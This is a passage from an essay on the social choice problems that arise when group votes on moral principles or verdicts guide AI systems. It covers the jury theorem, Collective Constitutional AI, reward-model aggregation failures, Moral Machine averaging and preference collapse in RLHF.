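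In one example, a decision is right if at least two of three conditions hold. The group is often in a situation where only the first and third conditions hold, but each member has a 50 per cent chance of noticing both, a 25 per cent chance of noticing only the first, and a 25 per cent chance of noticing only the third. In every other situation, members see the facts correctly. A member who notices just one condition cannot tell whether another also holds. In a direct vote, such a member has to guess, and even if members guess as well as possible, a group of three is wrong 17.2 per cent of the time. If the members instead report honestly on each condition, one person can supply the condition that another missed, and the group is wrong only 12.5 per cent of the time.

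This advantage usually becomes very small in large groups. In a large committee whose members are right about each condition 60 per cent of the time, an honest direct vote fails when both conditions hold, because only 36 per cent of members accept both. But if members who accept exactly one condition vote for disclosure 40 per cent of the time, expected support is about 55 per cent when both conditions hold, 45 per cent when one holds and 35 per cent when neither does. A large committee would then almost always decide correctly. De Clippel and Eliaz prove that a voting strategy with this result exists for almost every way in which members' information could depend on the facts. They also construct an exception in which large groups can reach the right answer by voting on premises but not by voting on the outcome.

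An ethics committee is unlikely to vote like this. Its members would sometimes have to support a disclosure they think is wrong, and how often would depend on how reliable they believe everyone is. They may also disagree about what makes a decision correct, whereas de Clippel and Eliaz assume they agree. Models of honest voting are therefore probably a better guide to what happens when people vote on moral questions, and in those models the procedures can differ greatly even in large groups.

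### Whether there is a right answer to find

The jury theorem applies most easily to questions of fact. Whether disclosure would prevent serious harm does not depend on the committee's vote, even if nobody can be sure of the answer beforehand. It is less clear that moral questions have answers independent of the vote. Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* notes that some people similarly wonder whether political questions have correct answers and, if they do, why ordinary voters should be good at finding them. Estlund nevertheless argues that part of democracy's value lies in applying intelligence to what should be done.

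Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some contexts the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. In those contexts, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either procedure. But they point out that people who lose a vote often accept the decision as legitimate and still think it was wrong. If such a view can be justified, the vote was about something the majority could get wrong. Moral disagreement is usually like this, in that a member who opposed disclosure does not come to think it was permissible just because the committee approved it.

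Someone who rejects moral truth could replace it with another target, such as the judgment a person would reach after reflecting with full information. The theorem would then be about the chance that today's vote matches that judgment. This works for a group only if its members would all reach the same judgment. A utilitarian and a believer in natural rights might reflect for years and still disagree, in which case there would be no shared answer for their vote to find.

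The models assume both that moral truth exists and that everyone applies the correct rule. Suppose the system may disclose only if the relative is trustworthy, but the hospital's rule omits this condition. A committee of 101 could be almost certain to judge consent and harm correctly and still release records to untrustworthy relatives every time. Members who voted on disclosure by applying the same rule would make the same mistake. The accuracy results are therefore good evidence for voting on the conditions of an agreed and correct rule, but not for deciding what the rule should be.

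### Shared errors

The jury theorem requires members to err independently. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that if voters partly follow the same opinion leaders, the majority can still be more trustworthy than a single voter, as long as the leaders' influence is not overwhelming. In ethics, shared influences may be stronger and harder to notice, because people who share a religion, profession or culture may all have learned the same mistake.

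Suppose that a common upbringing leaves each person with only a 30 per cent chance of being right on one moral question in five, and that the chance is 67.5 per cent on the others. Each person is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. If errors were independent, a large enough group would be almost certain to be right on every question. In this case, a large group is almost certain to be right on four questions out of five and wrong on the fifth, so its accuracy never rises much above 80 per cent. Adding people with the same upbringing would not help, though adding people with a different one might.

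One person's errors can also be linked. If a member's general attitude to privacy affects both answers, a member who is wrong about consent is more likely to be wrong about harm too. In the extreme case, each member is right about both conditions 60 per cent of the time and wrong about both the rest of the time. When both conditions hold, 60 per cent of a large group accepts both, and the dilemma disappears. Members judge each condition no more accurately than before, but the premise-based procedure loses its advantage because each member's mistakes now occur together.

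### Whether people judge principles or cases more reliably

In all these models of honest voting, members reach their verdicts by applying a rule to the premises, but many people judge moral cases more directly. Suppose each of three members has a 65 per cent chance of being right about disclosure, whatever the facts, without working it out from consent and harm. Their majority is right about 72 per cent of the time. If they voted on the premises with a competence of 0.6, and each condition had an even chance of holding, they would be right 71 per cent of the time. A small advantage in judging cases could therefore be enough to justify a direct vote in a small committee.

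The models assume a level of competence rather than measuring it, so they cannot show whether people have this advantage. In Toulmin's account of the National Commission, members agreed more readily on cases than on the reasons for their judgments. That is evidence of confidence and agreement but not of accuracy, because the eleven members could have agreed just as readily if they shared a bias.

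To measure accuracy directly, researchers would need to know the right moral answers independently of what people think. They could instead test whether people give the same answer when asked twice or when an irrelevant detail changes. Frequent changes in their answers would suggest unreliability, since someone who gives opposite answers to the same question must be wrong at least once. Researchers would learn less from stable answers, because a person can be consistently wrong.

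In a large group, a small difference in competence matters less than whether people are right more than half the time. With 101 independent voters, a majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but only about 16 per cent of the time if each has a 45 per cent chance. People can be right less than half the time about either moral theories or individual cases. A public that shares a prejudice may decide many cases wrongly even though it accepts a principle of equality that would have corrected those decisions. A public may also approve a benefits rule that sounds fair, and see its flaw only after learning of someone like the disabled woman in Toulmin's example.

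## What happens when AI systems apply collective principles or verdicts

When a group's votes guide an AI system, people vote once, and the system then handles requests that none of them saw. An ethics committee, by contrast, normally applies its own principles or, if it votes on verdicts, sees each case before deciding it. With an AI system, a model has to turn the group's principles into verdicts, or an algorithm has to turn the group's verdicts into a general rule. Either step can change what the group ends up supporting.

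### A constitution from a thousand people

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues describe an early attempt to train a language model on principles chosen by the public. They recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants wrote statements about how a chatbot should behave and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. Each had to vote on 30 statements before adding any, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

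Moderators reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, abuse and requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". An algorithm then sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. A statement accepted by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723.

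The test was stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. If both groups liked a statement equally, about 85 per cent of each had to agree for it to pass. A statement that everyone in the larger group and half of the smaller group accepted would have had more than 80 per cent support overall, but it would have scored 0.5 and failed. This protects only minorities that the algorithm identifies as a group. People who make up 5 per cent of each group could unanimously oppose a statement and hardly affect its score.

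The votes ranked the statements, but the researchers decided how many to keep. They chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements, because an idea that appeared several times would have had more weight in training. Finally, they rewrote each statement as an instruction, changing "AI should be respectful", for example, to "Choose the response that is most respectful".

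Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful and the standard model slightly more harmless, though the difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant.

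A model trained on the public's principles need not give the public's verdicts. On questions from US opinion surveys, the public model's answers matched Americans' answers less closely than the standard model's did, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, probably as a result of the principles about impartiality. This is not necessarily a mistake, since people who want a chatbot to be impartial may still have opinions of their own.

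The public model was sometimes more willing to answer than the standard model. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The principle of objectivity seems to have led the public model to answer when the evidence was strong and to refuse when the question was political, although no participant had voted on how to separate these cases.

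The project also had no way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that earlier work had not investigated whether such models follow particular principles. It also cited research in which a few general principles were enough to make a model fairly harmless, while more specific ones helped to control the details of its behaviour. Huang and colleagues added each principle independently and left the model to handle conflicts between them, which they list as a limitation of the study. The participants mostly agreed about the statements, but people can easily agree that a system should respect privacy and that it should protect people from harm, and the hospital committee starts to disagree when a request makes those two principles conflict.

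### The same principles with different results

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford and colleagues measured how much it matters how a system combines its principles. They started with three collections of human choices between pairs of chatbot responses: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. A language model proposed principles that might explain the choices, then judged whether each principle applied to each pair and, if so, which response it favoured. The researchers built a constitution from up to 30 of these principles and used it to predict choices they had held back. They did this with six sets of models, giving 18 combinations of models and data.

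The table shows average results when a language model read the whole constitution and chose a response, and when each applicable principle had one vote. Refinement means discarding weak principles early and rewriting middling ones using examples where they succeeded and failed.

| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge predicts the human choice | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority of principles predicts the human choice | 60.7% | 64.6% |
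| The two methods agree with each other | 73.4% | 78.4% |

With the original principles, the two methods chose different responses in more than a quarter of the pairs, whereas a coin toss would differ from either method in half of them. When priority went to the applicable principle with the best record, the choices matched the model judge's even less often, 71.0 per cent of the time before refinement and 75.2 per cent after.

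The model judge's early advantage may come from its own standards rather than the constitution. A model can use them to fill the gaps in a vague or incomplete list of principles, while a vote count depends only on how the principles apply to each response. Refining the principles nearly eliminated the difference in accuracy, which suggests that the judge had been making up for poor principles. But the two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs.

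Replacing the model that interprets the principles also changed the results. When two different models both classed a principle as applicable, they agreed on which response it favoured only about 73 per cent of the time, and refinement made almost no difference. When the same model judged twice, it agreed with itself 80.5 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement between models therefore comes from inconsistency within each model, and some from differences in how they interpret the same words. A hospital that kept its constitution but switched to another supplier's model could start making different decisions without a new vote.

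Making the combination method easy to inspect also has a drawback. A decision tree, which checks one principle at a time, needs at most 63 endpoints to represent a fixed order of priority among 31 principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree representing an exact majority vote of 31 principles needs at least 32,768. A developer who insists on a small tree will therefore tend to get a rule in which a few principles take priority and the rest hardly matter, even if people wanted all of them to count.

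These data are choices between chatbot responses, not verdicts on moral dilemmas. Some of the PRISM conversations raise social and ethical questions, but many choices in such collections depend on clarity, length or tone. The constitutions were attempts to explain choices people had already made, rather than principles chosen by vote. Some of the models were small, such as GPT-5.4-nano, so the strongest models of late 2026 might agree more often. The study is good evidence that a list of principles does not determine verdicts by itself, but it does not show how often models would disagree about a request like the one before the hospital committee.

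Inferring principles from people's choices also risks getting their reasons wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote to a chatbot in nonsense words. One response asked the user to rephrase "in English". The rater preferred the other response, which was longer and asked what the words meant. A model might infer that people like detailed answers, but the rater's stated reason was that the first response seemed dismissive.

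Bell and colleagues therefore built a constitution from people's written reasons and from general statements of their values. Survey participants preferred it to one inferred from choices alone, and found it more coherent and better grounded morally. The general statements were needed because ordinary conversations rarely raise serious dangers, so ratings of them reveal little about how people want an AI to handle those dangers.

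### Principles as voters

Combining votes from principles can raise the same problems as combining votes from people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) analyses a training method in which each principle is used to compare pairs of responses. Developers fit a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, to these comparisons and then train the main model to produce high-scoring responses. If response A is better than response B under every principle, A should score higher, but the paper proves that it sometimes won't. For example, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher score.

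A reward model can rank two responses in the opposite order from a principle because it has to score all responses with one formula, so that it can also score responses it has never seen. Suppose the formula is a weighted sum of two features, and the developers limit the total size of the weights. The principle depends mainly on the second feature and slightly on the first. In the training data, some responses differ greatly on the first feature, but differences on the second are tiny, so the formula fits the data best overall when nearly all the weight is on the first feature. If response A is then slightly worse than B on the first feature and slightly better on the second, the principle favours A, but the formula gives B the higher score.

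With several principles, developers do not need to limit the size of the formula's weights, because disagreement among the principles has a similar effect. A formula that strongly favours one side of a dispute incurs a large penalty for contradicting the other, which keeps the weights small. Large or common differences between responses then shape the formula, which can get a small difference wrong even when all the principles agree about it.

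A 2024 paper by Ge and colleagues had already shown that this can happen with weighted sums. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it can also happen with more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, if their parameters are suitably limited. The problem can arise with only two principles, one with twice the weight of the other. For weighted sums, Hollender and Kraiczy recover the guarantee under idealised conditions, in which the training comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and all the differences are the same size. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent set of majority judgments.

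This result has no defence, unlike the hospital committee's premise-based decision to release the data. The committee members all opposed release but disagreed on the reasons, so someone could argue that the reasons should prevail over the verdict. In this case, the principles are the reasons, and all of them favour the response that loses. However, the result comes from constructed examples, and Hollender and Kraiczy do not report how often it happens in trained models.

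### Turning verdicts on crashes into a rule

Researchers have also tried starting with verdicts. The Moral Machine website asked visitors what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone, for example whether it should hit a wall and kill its passengers or swerve and kill a pedestrian. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), one of the site's researchers said its original purpose was purely descriptive. But Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues proposed using the answers to automate such decisions in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They had about 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million people, an average of 14 each.

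Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each person to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Use the answers to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims and their ages.
3. Combine the individual models into one model of the whole population by averaging their weights.
4. When a car faces a new dilemma, use the combined model to work out how the population would rank the available outcomes, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

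The car would use this procedure only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle what to do.

Although people voted on cases, the result is a general rule, and it can overrule the majority in a particular case. Suppose three people compare saving two pedestrians crossing illegally with saving one crossing legally.

| | Weight of each life | Extra weight for crossing legally | Whom to save |
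|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 8 | The two |
| Person 2 | 10 | 8 | The two |
| Person 3 | 10 | 18 | The one |
| Average | 10 | 11.3 | The one |

Two of the three would save the two pedestrians, but under the averaged rule the car saves the one. Averaging therefore gives up the main attraction of voting on verdicts, which was that the majority's view would prevail in each case. In return, the car can decide cases that nobody has considered, and its rankings of outcomes cannot form a cycle. If everyone's weights give the same outcome the highest estimated score, so do the averaged weights.

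Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule in the last step hardly matters under their model, because every common rule makes the outcome with the highest average score a winner. This result depends on describing the population as random variation around a single set of average scores. A population divided into opposing camps may not fit that description, and different voting rules can then choose different outcomes.

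Noothigattu and colleagues also wanted to prevent what they call "glaringly inconsistent choices". Suppose half the population ranks five outcomes A, B, C, D, E, and the other half ranks them D, E, A, B, C. Under the Borda count, an outcome gets four points for each first place, three for each second place and so on. Counting each half as one ballot, A wins with six points to D's five. If B and C become unavailable, the points for the remaining places change and D beats A by three to two. The car would then switch from A to D because two losing outcomes had disappeared. They prove that this cannot happen when their model is combined with the Borda count.

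The rule depends on which features the researchers include. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) discusses another analysis of the Moral Machine data and argues that leaving out race and ethnicity is itself an ethical choice. Most people would approve of leaving them out, but the respondents did not choose to do so, so the resulting weights are not simply a record of what people value.

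Averaging may give a minority less influence than its size suggests. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how often the smaller of two groups, each with uniform preferences, prevails when they disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the smaller group wins a smaller share of these disagreements than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups' values diverge.

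A simple calculation shows why. Suppose outcomes have two features, and draw each group's priorities as an arrow of the same length. The angle between the arrows measures how far the groups' values differ. The averaged rule points in a direction between them, closer to the majority's arrow. If 40 per cent of people are in the minority and disputes are spread evenly over the possible differences between outcomes, the minority wins this often:

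| Angle between the groups' priorities | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 40% |
| 90° | 37% |
| 150° | 26% |
| 170° | 11% |

If the majority and minority have exactly opposite priorities, the minority never wins. When they nearly agree, the minority wins a share of disputes close to its share of the population, but they have few disputes.

Dishonest answers can make this worse, because the majority can exaggerate its priorities in the direction opposite to the minority's until the average matches what the majority really wants. Because it is larger, it can do this whatever the minority reports. If strategic voting leads to a stable outcome, in which neither group can do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. These results come from a simplified model, and a million visitors to a website would struggle to coordinate such a strategy, but the loss under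 honest voting requires no coordination.

### Pooled ratings

Developers of language models use verdicts on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is trained on comparisons made by people instead of comparisons based on principles. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys how this training handles disagreement. The standard method treats conflicting ratings as noisy measurements of one shared standard. If the raters have different values, fitting a single score to their choices amounts to a voting rule.

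With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, that rule is a form of the Borda count. It ranks responses by how often people would prefer each one to another drawn at random. Suppose 100 people rank three responses to the relative's request for a patient's data: full disclosure, a short summary and a refusal. Of the 100, 55 rank them in that order, and the other 45 put the summary first, the refusal second and full disclosure last.

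| | Preferred to the second alternative listed | Preferred to the third alternative listed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure (against summary, refusal) | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Summary (against full disclosure, refusal) | 45% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refusal (against full disclosure, summary) | 45% | 0% | 22.5% |

The summary gets the highest score, although a majority prefers full disclosure. Halpern and colleagues explain that this rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over those with both strong support and strong opposition. That may be sensible if a system has to serve everyone. Critics of the Borda count object that it can reward blandness.

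A small change in how developers prepare the data can reverse the result. Many developers replace the ratings for each pair of responses with the majority's choice before training. In the ideal case, the score then ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. Full disclosure beats both alternatives by 55 to 45, so it now comes first. The system therefore releases the whole record instead of a summary, even though the raters' choices haven't changed.

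The result can also depend on how many versions of a response are in the data. Suppose the original method is used, the candidates include nine almost identical wordings of full disclosure, and people split evenly between any two of them. Nine of the summary's ten comparisons are now with full disclosure, and its average falls to 50.5 per cent. Each version of full disclosure averages 51 per cent and so ranks above the summary. This is a practical concern because language models readily produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded regions, but someone must first decide when two responses count as similar.

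Majority preferences among responses may also form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. No single set of scores can represent a cycle, so the reward model's ranking has to contradict at least one majority. One alternative is to keep the disagreement and choose among the responses at random, using probabilities that no other set can beat on average in majority comparisons. Some variety is probably welcome in creative writing. In the hospital, though, two patients' relatives could make identical requests and get different answers, which is hard to justify to the one who loses.

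Comparisons between responses reveal little about how much people care. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses can look the same as one split evenly between people with strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to tell such populations apart. This matters for avoiding answers that half the population finds intolerable.

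Training can then amplify the majority's view. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer response X to response Y, and the model was initially equally likely to give either. If the developers give the learned scores a low weight, the model gives X 60 per cent of the time. In the standard formula, a weight ten times as large raises this to 98 per cent. Users would then hardly ever see Y, although 40 per cent of the raters preferred it. Halpern and colleagues call this "preference collapse".

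Developers can reduce the effect by optimising less strongly. They can also train several reward models for different groups, show users more than one answer, or adapt a model to each person. These methods work better for requests for advice than for decisions about someone else's data. The hospital can show several opinions about privacy to the relative, but it still has to release the record or withhold it.

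### What researchers have observed and what they have proved

Most of these failures are mathematical possibilities. Only the first two rows of the table report measurements of working systems.

| What people or principles voted on | What goes wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General statements about chatbot behaviour (Huang and colleagues) | The model's answers to opinion questions are less like the public's | Observed: 2 to 3 points lower than the standard model for every political group |
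| Pairs of chatbot responses, from which a model inferred principles (*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*) | The same principles select different responses | Observed: two ways of combining them agree 73.4% of the time, or 78.4% after refinement |
| Pairs of responses, with principles as voters (Hollender and Kraiczy) | A response that every principle ranks lower gets a higher reward | Theory only |
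| Pairs of crash outcomes, averaged into one rule (*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*) | A minority wins less than its share of disputes | Theory only, for two uniform groups |
| Pairs of responses, pooled into one score (Halpern and colleagues) | Paraphrases change the ranking, and no score can represent a majority cycle | Theory only, under idealised conditions |

None of this evidence shows how often an AI system's moral verdicts contradict principles that the same people have approved. To find out, researchers would have to ask one group to vote on both the verdicts and the principles, as in the combined method that Caputo proposes.

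### Whether aggregation only moves the moral choices

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that developers cannot avoid making ethical choices by telling a system to follow society's views, because society has no single view. Developers must first decide whose views count, how to find out what those people think, and how to combine the answers. They can't leave these decisions to the system, because it can't consult anyone until they are made.

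The choice of whose views to count can decide the outcome. A driverless car that learned how fast to drive only from its passengers would leave out the people who breathe its pollution. Votes also usually exclude children, who make up about a quarter of the world's population, and future generations, who cannot vote at all. If AI systems ever had a vote, anyone able to copy them could create enough voters to outnumber everyone else.

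Measuring people's views is no easier. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. If her car copied her behaviour, it would speed, but if it followed her view of how she should drive, it would slow down. Either could be called her real view. Studies of how people value the future also produce enormously different results, partly because they use different measures.

An AI system that combines people's judgments also applies voting rules that nobody voted on. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it, in effect let people vote as often as they liked, and a small number of persistent users taught it obscenities. One vote per person might have worked better, but that is also a choice about how much each view should count. The reliability scores in Szabo and Modgil's firefighting robot involve a similar choice, and nobody voted on them either.

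Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, extend the objection to moral reasoning itself. They say that combining people's opinions does not replace the task of weighing moral considerations but "merely relocates it—often opaquely". Their example is a system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. They score each option on three considerations:

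| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historically important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | + | Neutral | − |
| Leave it up | − | + | + |

Leaving the post up has two favourable scores and removing it has one. If an option needs two favourable scores to be permissible, only leaving the post up is permissible, but if any unfavourable score rules an option out, neither option is. Even if a vote settles which considerations are relevant, whoever chooses between these rules could still decide the outcome.

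Baum and Slavkovik also doubt that every question should be decided collectively. If someone thinks nudity is wrong and wants their own phone to block it, a public vote on what is acceptable would override a decision that should be theirs. They still allow for collective input, but want its assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge.

Advocates of social choice can accept much of this. Halpern and colleagues argue that developers who train a model on conflicting ratings are already combining people's values, usually without saying how. On this view, social choice theory can help expose the moral choices hidden in the training method, because it lets developers identify the rule they are using, find out where it fails and compare it with others. Noothigattu and colleagues also cite an argument by Conitzer and others that combining many people's moral views may cancel out individual mistakes.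 Like the jury theorem, that argument holds only if people err independently.

A fair procedure may also have value even if it isn't neutral. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may accept the result of a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. Baum accepts that public input can reduce how far developers impose their own views, but thinks this is a weak argument for seeking it, because developers must still justify every remaining choice.

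The objection is right that no way of combining votes is morally neutral, as the reversal between the summary and full disclosure illustrates, but this does not mean that developers might as well choose the verdicts themselves. Choosing a cut-off for public statements is different from writing all the statements, especially if the developers publish the votes, as Huang and colleagues did, so that others can try a different cut-off. The objection is harder to answer when a model settles conflicts between principles during training, because outsiders who can recount the votes still cannot read the rule by which the model chose between privacy and safety.
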